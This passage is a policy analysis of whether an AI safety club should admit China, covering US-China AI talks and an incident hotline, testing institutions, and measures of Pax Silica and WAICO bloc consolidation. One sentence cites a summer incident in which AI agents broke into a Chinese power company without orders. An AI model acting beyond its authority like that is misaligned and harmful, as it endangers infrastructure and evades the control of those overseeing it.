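Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for starting without China in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure a lead in powerful AI by protecting its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and it would share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries that supported its effort to promote democracy. Eventually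 its rivals would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same deal.

Amodei's coalition would make alliance a condition, since a country would have to support the coalition to earn its benefits. The coalition also needs a lead large and lasting enough to bargain with. Recent estimates put the best open models, most of them Chinese, only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. China also may not want the obvious reward, access to advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, noted "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best chip it is allowed to buy. He thought China was many years behind in making its own.

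The physicist Max Tegmark objected to Amodei's whole strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control the systems the coalition would be racing to build, so the winner could lose control of them before using its lead. The two disagree largely about timing. Amodei's plan works best if whoever builds powerful AI first can control it, while Tegmark wants countries to set safety standards before anyone builds it.

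A US lead in AI might still make cooperation with China easier in domestic politics. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump feels free to approve talks with China because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead.

If a club started without China, its members could begin checking one another's laboratories sooner because they would not first have to settle a dispute over inspections. Members need to believe one another's test results, and China has been unwilling to accept inspections that expose model weights and training processes.

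Shared tests can also leak dangerous knowledge. Evaluators can't judge whether a model can help someone attack a power grid unless they know what a useful answer looks like. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the American system for testing models' cyber abilities, created by the executive order of June 2026, uses a classified benchmark because a public one could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations. The US government is very unlikely to give that benchmark to China. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system's safety without access to the system, which officials in Washington could easily interpret as a request for American technology.

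Finally, China could use membership to block or weaken the club's standards. In COCOM, any single member could stop a sale. The founders could prevent such a veto by choosing majority voting, so the risk of one is a poor reason to exclude China. Verification and leakage are harder problems because they would remain under any voting rule.

### The case for admission

A club without China could regulate how its members use Chinese models but would have no say over how Chinese developers train and test them before release. A serious accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm the club's members as much as one in California.

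Excluding China may also make safety rules look like containment. Beijing already sees American laboratories moving closer to the national-security agencies, and the Asia Society thinks this makes even technical exchanges politically charged. Chinese experts who want stricter rules are a minority in a policy community focused on growth. If a hostile group set those rules, opponents could easily dismiss them as containment. This argument is plausible, but the record is mixed, since the same experts set up CnAISDA while the United States was tightening its chip controls and running the institutes' network without China.

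Some safety work is less sensitive than the rest. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues ask whether cooperation in a given area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They judge that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

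Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, ideally without revealing the system. Two rivals have good reason to develop them together, because neither would trust a device that the other had designed alone. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for reporting accidents, and two governments can agree on what a report should contain without disclosing how their models work. Joint tests for dangerous abilities are riskier, because a partner may learn from a good test how to bring those abilities out.

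The founders may be right that they cannot yet verify China's compliance, but working with Chinese researchers on how to verify it is among the safer things they could do.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The two governments have also talked directly, outside any club. Officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington. The Asia Society says this was mainly because both countries had sent diplomats and security officials who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models.

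Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. The first exchange took place during trade consultations in September, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. At their Washington summit later that month, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November, the White House announced (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

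It was unclear whether the two countries had even agreed on a name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it kept calling the technology artificial intelligence.

The harder problem was deciding what counts as an incident. It might be a stolen model, an intrusion by AI agents or a market crash, and each would require different people on the line. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, listed three practical topics the two sides could agree on in November: how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to give more countries a voice. The account also called for consequences if a side failed to report. The incidents of that summer show why both countries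 might want such an agreement. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without orders, Washington would need a quick and believable way to tell Beijing that it was not an attack.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent went further, saying he expected the US and China to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

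Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. Trump told NBC afterwards that both sides favoured some minimum safeguards but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the regional summit in the same city, he said the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*).

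The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons, but he described it once as covering any military decision and once as covering only major operations. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version of the rule but might not break the second. In the Chinese account, reported in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi called more generally for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

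Officials scheduled their own exchange for 27 November, and its outcome is not yet clear. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A safety club would need to settle that subject, which the leaders had not reached.

The dialogue is still evidence against the strongest claim for admission, that China will not cooperate on safety with a country that denies it technology. China kept talking in the same week that Washington tightened its chip controls. But an incident channel requires almost nothing of either side. China might be less willing to agree to demanding duties, such as licensing its developers, with a government that would not let it buy chips.

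Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for AI companies to host outside evaluators, for industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Companies can take that step on their own, but global cooperation depends on governments.

### Which offices could deliver

The Asia Society thinks the talks could stall even if both presidents want an agreement, because in each country the people who know how to test frontier models have little power and the officials in charge lack that skill. It calls this an "expertise-authority gap".

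| Task | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the talks | Treasury, with a small staff for AI | Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also leads the trade talks |
| Testing models | CAISI, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency for nuclear risks | Several institutions in CnAISDA, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Controlling releases | No general power, only voluntary testing | The CAC, China's internet regulator, through registration of AI services |
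| Speaking for the country on AI abroad | State Department and White House offices | Foreign ministry, which has little technical capacity |

CAISI has more experience testing general-purpose models than any other part of the US government, but it can only make recommendations. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. CAISI published its assessment of China's GLM-5.2 in July, so any pause was either short or incomplete.

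The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep an AI service off the domestic market, but it has focused mainly on political content. Its technical partners have published a risk framework that covers chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, as well as loss of control. The framework gives negotiators a shared starting point, but no Chinese office has both the skill to test for those dangers and the authority to act on the results.

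Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries based on whether they license frontier developers and can enforce their rules. The United States, the likely founder of a club, has no such licensing system and would currently fail. Founders who wanted to exclude China on these grounds would first have to pass new laws at home.

The Asia Society expects at least a year or two of work on technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow agreements. Nuclear and biological misuse might be the easiest place to start, since neither government wants third parties to get such weapons. The US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024, and helped design a filter whose method other developers can use. The briefing also proposes cybersecurity as an early topic, but acknowledges that Chinese hacking of American infrastructure makes it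 especially sensitive. For now, cooperation on cybersecurity may not be able to go beyond an incident channel.

### Designs between membership and exclusion

A club can give participants different levels of access. A small core of members could share closed models and sensitive tests, while researchers from any country worked on verification, accident reporting and general test methods. The International AI Safety Report already had Chinese contributors while China was outside the network of AI safety institutes. This design deals well with leakage, but China would still have no way to get the benefits reserved for core members.

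A safety club could admit China if it met published entry criteria. The Montreal Protocol let a country outside the treaty trade like a member if it could show that it met the limits. An AI club could require a national testing body with its own staff and budget, published methods, and the power to delay a release. CnAISDA would not qualify as Singer and colleagues described it, but its supporters could use the list to argue for the money and authority it lacked from their own government. The founders would have to apply the criteria to every country, including themselves and friendly countries without an institute, and admit China if it qualified. If the United States still refused, Chinese officials who had argued for compliance would look foolish, and other governments would see that meeting the criteria did not guarantee admission.

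As an observer, China could attend some meetings and comment on draft standards without voting or seeing sensitive tests. China couldn't veto decisions, but its experts would learn what the club expects. WAICO allows observers too, so China and the United States could each sit in on the other's organisation, if both were willing. Beijing might consider observer status humiliating for the world's second AI power, but it would be easier to accept if the club fixed a date for reviewing full membership.

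Swing states could also certify models for both sides. Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* describes South Korea, Singapore and India as go-betweens for competing regimes, and Singapore has already worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on testing models for weaknesses. The US government has put that academy on a trade blacklist, which makes it awkward for American officials to work with it. A Singaporean laboratory might run an agreed set of tests on an American and a Chinese model, then tell both governments which tests each had passed. Neither developer would have to show its weights to the other's government.

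The certifier would need very good security, since it would hold both countries' secrets. It would also need both countries' trust, but all three of Tran's examples belong to Pax Silica. Singapore also now needs American licences for advanced chips, so Beijing could reasonably ask whether Singapore's laboratory would dare to fail an important American model. Two certifiers working together, one from Pax Silica and one from WAICO, would be more credible. Brazil or Indonesia might host the second, though either would probably need several years and substantial outside help to build a laboratory able to test frontier models.

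## How to measure whether blocs are consolidating

Bloc consolidation involves three changes: ties grow closer within groups, ties weaken between groups, and states that choose a side lose access to the other. These changes can happen separately. For example, club members might trade more with one another without trading less with anyone else, which would be closer cooperation but not a split. No single number measures all three, so the table lists seven proposed indicators, with readings from late November 2026.

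| Indicator | Data source | Latest reading | Change that would count for consolidation | Change that would count against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap of membership | Dated lists of signatures | One state in both Pax Silica and WAICO, against about five by chance | Kazakhstan leaves one group under pressure from the other | More states join both |
| Exclusivity clauses | Founding texts, project contracts, letters to members | None in either founding text, one in an American draft letter | Either group adopts a rule against joining the other | A written promise that members may join other groups |
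| Origin of chips and cloud services | Customs data, licence applications, procurement records | No comparable national figures | Members of each group drop the other side's suppliers | States in both groups keep buying from both sides |
| Model use by country | Surveys, procurement and hosting records | No reliable national figures | Use divides along group lines | The same models stay popular in both groups |
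| Research collaboration | Databases of scientific papers | Up to 2021, strong US ties with 46 countries and Chinese ties with 17 | Countries growing closer to both lose ties with one | More countries grow closer to both |
| Joint testing or mutual recognition across the divide | Agreements and reports of testing bodies | No mutual recognition between the United States and China | Testing bodies stop working with the other side | One side accepts a test result from the other |
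| Access for a state that meets the safety conditions but no alliance condition | Admissions and licence decisions | No direct test, because no club exists | The club refuses a qualified state | The state gets the same access as an ally |

Three of the seven measures have no usable data, and they bear most directly on whether a club makes states choose between blocs. Membership lists are much easier to obtain, so people will probably cite them more than they should.

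### The overlap between Pax Silica and WAICO

Pax Silica had 24 member countries at the end of June 2026, and WAICO has 37 named members. If joining one group had no bearing on joining the other, we would expect about 4.6 of the UN's 193 members to belong to both (24 × 37 / 193). The actual overlap is one country, Kazakhstan.

The membership lists are fairly reliable. SESEC names 37 WAICO members, of which only Kazakhstan is also in Pax Silica. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) confirms that the country signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June, three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement. If WAICO's unnamed 38th member also belonged to Pax Silica, the overlap would rise to two countries.

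On the American side, Italy's signing in July brought the total to 25 countries, which is the August figure in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Adding the Netherlands, whose signing date is disputed, makes 26. The EU is harder to count because the European Commission signed for the EU as a whole, but only seven of the 27 member states, including the Netherlands, have joined individually.

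| Pax Silica list | Countries | Expected overlap with WAICO's 37 | Actual overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of June 2026 | 24 | 4.6 | 1 |
| With Italy and the Netherlands | 26 | 5.0 | 1 |
| With all EU members | 46 | 8.8 | 1 |

The last row exaggerates the gap, because the EU's members did not make 27 separate decisions. Disputes over single countries hardly change the result. For example, Lithuania still planned to join in September, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026), but its signature would raise the expected overlap by only 0.2.

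Two random groups of 26 and 37 states would share at most one member only about 2 percent of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the low overlap. But governments don't join groups at random, and the two groups recruited different kinds of countries.

Accounting for region, by repeating the calculation within each continent and adding up the results, lowers the expected overlap only from 5.0 to 4.7. Africa contributes nothing to the total because WAICO has 13 members there and Pax Silica has none, but both groups recruited heavily in Asia, which offsets most of that loss.

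Income matters much more. By the World Bank's 2025 classification, about 64 UN members are high-income, including 20 of the 26 Pax Silica countries but only three of WAICO's 37 (Brunei, Oman and Russia). The overlap expected by chance is 20 × 3 / 64, or 0.9, among high-income states and 6 × 34 / 129, or 1.6, among the other 129, for a total of 2.5. An overlap of one or none would then occur nearly a quarter of the time. Much of the apparent separation could therefore arise because Pax Silica wanted countries with money and chip companies, while WAICO appealed to countries that wanted training.

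Adjusting for income may overcorrect, though, because many rich countries are also American allies and the indicator is supposed to detect the effects of alliances. The true baseline is probably between 2.5 and 5, so the low overlap is suggestive but not strong evidence of a split.

The Board of Peace, which the United States set up to oversee the reconstruction of Gaza, overlaps more with WAICO than Pax Silica does. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 26 members at the board's inaugural meeting in February 2026. Six of them later signed the WAICO agreement: Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. These governments were evidently willing to join both an American-led group and a Chinese-led one. Pax Silica's smaller overlap may come from its subject or from the countries Washington invited.

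The overlap was also low from the start. Both groups are about a year old or younger, and no state has left one for the other. Consolidation is a change over time, so low overlap at the founding shows only that the groups attracted different states. Kazakhstan is therefore worth watching. *From Critical Minerals to Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by the Turkish think tank ANKASAM, describes Kazakhstan's membership of Pax Silica as part of a strategy to diversify its economic partners. If Kazakhstan left WAICO after a warning from Washington, that one departure would be better evidence of consolidation than the overlap calculation.

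### Signatures and exclusivity clauses

A signature may reveal little about a state's policy. In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, announced in Washington that the Netherlands was joining Pax Silica. While there, he also lobbied against the Match Act, a proposed American law that would limit ASML's sales and servicing of chipmaking machines in China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). A membership count would put the Netherlands firmly in the American group, even though its government was trying to protect one of Europe's most important technology ties to China.

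Some countries can also appear to join twice. dpa-AFX's *Norway Joins US-led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) already listed the Philippines as a signatory in May. Yet *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) describes the country as moving toward joining later in the year, because it has not signed a separate framework agreement covering its planned industrial zone. When it signs, headlines may report a new member. The agreement would still matter, since it could contain obligations that the Declaration lacks.

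Estonia signed the June statement on AI but is only an observer in Pax Silica, according to *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Estonia, 2026). A reliable record would therefore list each state's status, the texts it has signed, the dates, and what each text obliges it to do.

General statements can attract both sides. Countries now in Pax Silica and WAICO signed the Paris summit's statement together in February 2025, before either group existed (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories included China, at least nine countries now in Pax Silica (among them India, Japan and Germany), and future WAICO members such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. This is a baseline for later summits. If members of the two groups could no longer sign even a vague text together, relations would have worsened. In 2026, however, both the United States and China supported the New Delhi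 declaration.

Exclusivity clauses are better evidence of consolidation than signatures because they directly make it harder for a country to join both groups. Neither the *Pax Silica Declaration* nor the WAICO agreement appears to contain one. The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, reproduced by Tulsa Today, has a harder tone. Its ten signatories call themselves "aligned partners" and want to keep sensitive technologies from "hostile actors", but they do not name those actors or restrict one another's membership in other groups.

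The working groups that the signatories plan to set up could still produce a restriction. One will deal with "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs". If it barred Chinese companies from supplying a member's ports or data centres, that would be an alliance condition even if the rule never mentioned WAICO. Kazakhstan's absence from the San Francisco Declaration would become significant if the other countries that joined in June could later sign and Kazakhstan could not.

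### Suppliers and models

The third and fourth indicators concern what states buy and use, and official statements are a poor substitute for purchasing and usage data. In *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*, Almheiri (2026), the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, writes that her country is "all in on the United States" for AI. Her job is to promote business between the two countries, and her statement includes no figures for what Emirati companies buy from China.

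A better measure would be each country's annual purchases of AI chips and cloud services, broken down by the supplier's nationality. New purchases reveal a change of supplier sooner than the total stock does, because a data centre may keep the same equipment for years. Researchers should record export licence applications as well as deliveries. If Malaysia installs fewer American chips next year, its companies may have switched to Huawei, or American officials may have refused the licences. Only a switch would show that Malaysian buyers' preferences had changed, although a refusal could push them toward China later.

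Chinese open-weight models have spread widely, but download counts do not show how much each country uses them. Government procurement records would be a reasonable place to start, because a ministry usually knows which model it runs. It would be a sign of consolidation if developers in Singapore and India, both in Pax Silica, stopped building on Chinese models while developers in WAICO countries gave up American ones. If only the first happened, researchers should check whether the newest Chinese models had fallen further behind.

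### Research collaboration before the groups existed

The most careful measurement so far uses scientific papers. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, collected 1,992,760 AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. For each year, they counted how many papers researchers in each pair of countries wrote together and how often the two countries' papers cited each other.

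Raw counts of joint papers would mislead because large countries collaborate more with everyone. In 2021, French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians. But the 52 made up almost 15 percent of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 made up about 5 percent of Italy's. France was therefore a much more important partner for Tunisia than for Italy.

To correct for size, Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks for each year. In these networks each country kept, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real number of joint papers, but the model otherwise assigned the partners at random. The strength of a tie is its z-score:

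z = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks

A tie counted as significant if its z-score averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021. By this measure, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries across several continents. China had 17, mostly with neighbours or countries with old connections to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The two had similar total numbers of international collaborations, so China's were less concentrated in unusually strong partnerships.

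The tie between the United States and China was not significant, although they had written more papers together than any other pair of countries since 2008. Their joint output kept growing, but more slowly than the random networks predicted from the growth of their research. The number of joint papers alone would therefore suggest that the two countries were growing closer, even though they were drifting apart relative to chance.

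Gallo and colleagues also tracked how ties changed between 2000 and 2021 for the 30 countries that published the most AI research. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both.

These co-authorship trends predicted later political alignment poorly. India, Singapore and South Korea all joined Pax Silica after their research ties had shifted toward China for two decades. None of the six countries growing closer to both sides has joined WAICO, while Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and Israel have joined Pax Silica. Scientists' choice of co-authors depends on universities, migration and funding, while governments join supply-chain groups for other reasons.

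The results for individual countries need some caution. A trend shows whether a tie strengthened or weakened, not how strong it was at the end. India, for example, still had a significant tie with the United States after years of decline. Some results also depend on the method. With a different statistical correction, Australia moved closer to both powers instead of only to China. The United States and China drifted apart under every method tested.

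The papers that Gallo and colleagues studied end in 2021, so the polarisation they found predates Pax Silica, WAICO and the American chip controls of October 2022. A new safety club would therefore begin with research networks that were already separating. Repeating the study with papers from 2022 onward would show whether the separation sped up. Any effect of a club would probably be easiest to see in the six countries growing closer to both powers, since they have the most cross-bloc ties to lose. If the club was founded in 2026, the effect might take years to appear, because researchers often finish and publish projects they began before it existed.

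### Testing across the divide and access without an alliance

The lack of mutual recognition between the United States and China may not be due to blocs if countries cooperate little on testing with anyone. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Chinese-led organisation, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. It found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in exchanging information about risks across borders and in holding joint exercises.

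Countries without a working system for collecting incident reports have little to share, even with allies. A fair assessment would therefore compare cooperation across the divide with cooperation inside each group. If allies began recognising one another's tests while the gap between the groups stayed the same, ties within a bloc would have grown, which meets only one of the three parts of the definition of consolidation.

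The report is a small example of cooperation between the two blocs. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it, with contributors from Huawei, Alibaba and the British Standards Institution. Researchers could count such projects each year, but a joint report is much weaker evidence of cooperation than a regulator relying on a foreign laboratory's test.

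The last indicator is whether a state that meets every safety condition but still buys from China gets the club's benefits. This is the most direct way to distinguish a safety club from an alliance. The nearest cases are discouraging. The Diffusion Rule capped Poland's chip imports regardless of its safety laws, and the June 2026 order barred British citizens although Britain had helped test the model's safeguards. But Washington made both decisions outside any club with published entry terms, and such a club might decide differently.

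Few states could take the test at present. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 countries and the EU, none of which has a developer at the AI frontier. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting incidents. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, none of them legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

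A club that admitted few states at first might look exclusive even if most applicants had simply not met the conditions. Conversely, a club could favor its allies by accepting strategies and voluntary guidance as proof of compliance, while still claiming to apply a safety standard. Researchers need to check what the rules require and whether anyone enforces them, both for members and for the states the club rejects.

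Brazil and Chile would make a good test because Schwab and colleagues describe both as legislating ahead of several G7 countries, but Brazil belongs to WAICO and Chile to Pax Silica. If both passed similar laws and a club admitted only Chile, the club would have to explain why. Smuggling risk might be a legitimate explanation, since the United States cited it when it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil in November 2026. The same rule covers Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, so membership does not guarantee easier access to chips. Kenya would be another good test, because it has joined WAICO and is drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

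### Separating a club's effect from the existing rivalry

A simple before-and-after comparison could badly misjudge a club's effect. Suppose a club's members bought 40 percent of their new AI equipment from Chinese companies before the club started and 25 percent two years later. The comparison would put the club's effect at 15 percentage points. But if the share in similar countries outside the club fell from 40 to 32 percent over the same period, other causes probably explain 8 points of the fall, and the club explains the other 7.

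That gap may still combine two effects. For example, the share might have fallen to 28 percent everywhere without the club, because American pressure was growing anyway. Relative to that level, the club might have lowered its members' share by 3 points, while Chinese companies that lost sales there offered discounts elsewhere and raised outsiders' share by 4 points. Both effects widen the difference between the groups, so the gap is a fair measure of consolidation, but it would overstate the club's effect on its own members' share.

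Researchers need to measure the baseline before governments start preparing to join a safety club. G42 was already phasing out Chinese hardware when Microsoft announced its investment in the company, so a record that began on the day of the deal would have missed much of the change. Researchers could settle the definitions and collect the first data now, before anyone knows who will found the club. That would make it harder for critics and supporters to choose measures later that suit their case.

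The choice of comparison countries matters just as much. States that join an American-led club may already be moving away from China, so a study could wrongly attribute that trend to the club. If a club published entry scores, researchers could compare states that just passed with states that just failed, which should be very similar. Pax Silica has no such scores. The EU's signature may already affect Lithuania, which otherwise looks like a state just outside the group. Researchers could at least check whether the countries they compare were following similar trends before one of them joined.

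Timing can rule out some explanations. Pax Silica's members joined at different dates between December 2025 and July 2026. If each country's purchases from China began to fall soon after it joined, the group would be a plausible cause. If every country's purchases began to fall in the same month, researchers should look for something that affected all of them at once, such as a new American rule or a better Nvidia chip.

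Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, and the United States extended its chip licences to Singapore and four other countries the next day. If Singapore's data centres now rent less computing power to Chinese companies, either event could be responsible. It would point to the licences if these rentals also fell in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which face the same licences but have not signed the declaration, and did not fall in Japan or Australia, which have signed it but were not among the five countries. A fall only in Singapore, Japan and Australia would point to the declaration. A rule restricting large rentals to Chinese customers took effect at the same time and applies to data centres everywhere, so even this comparison would need records of which rentals were large enough to require a licence.
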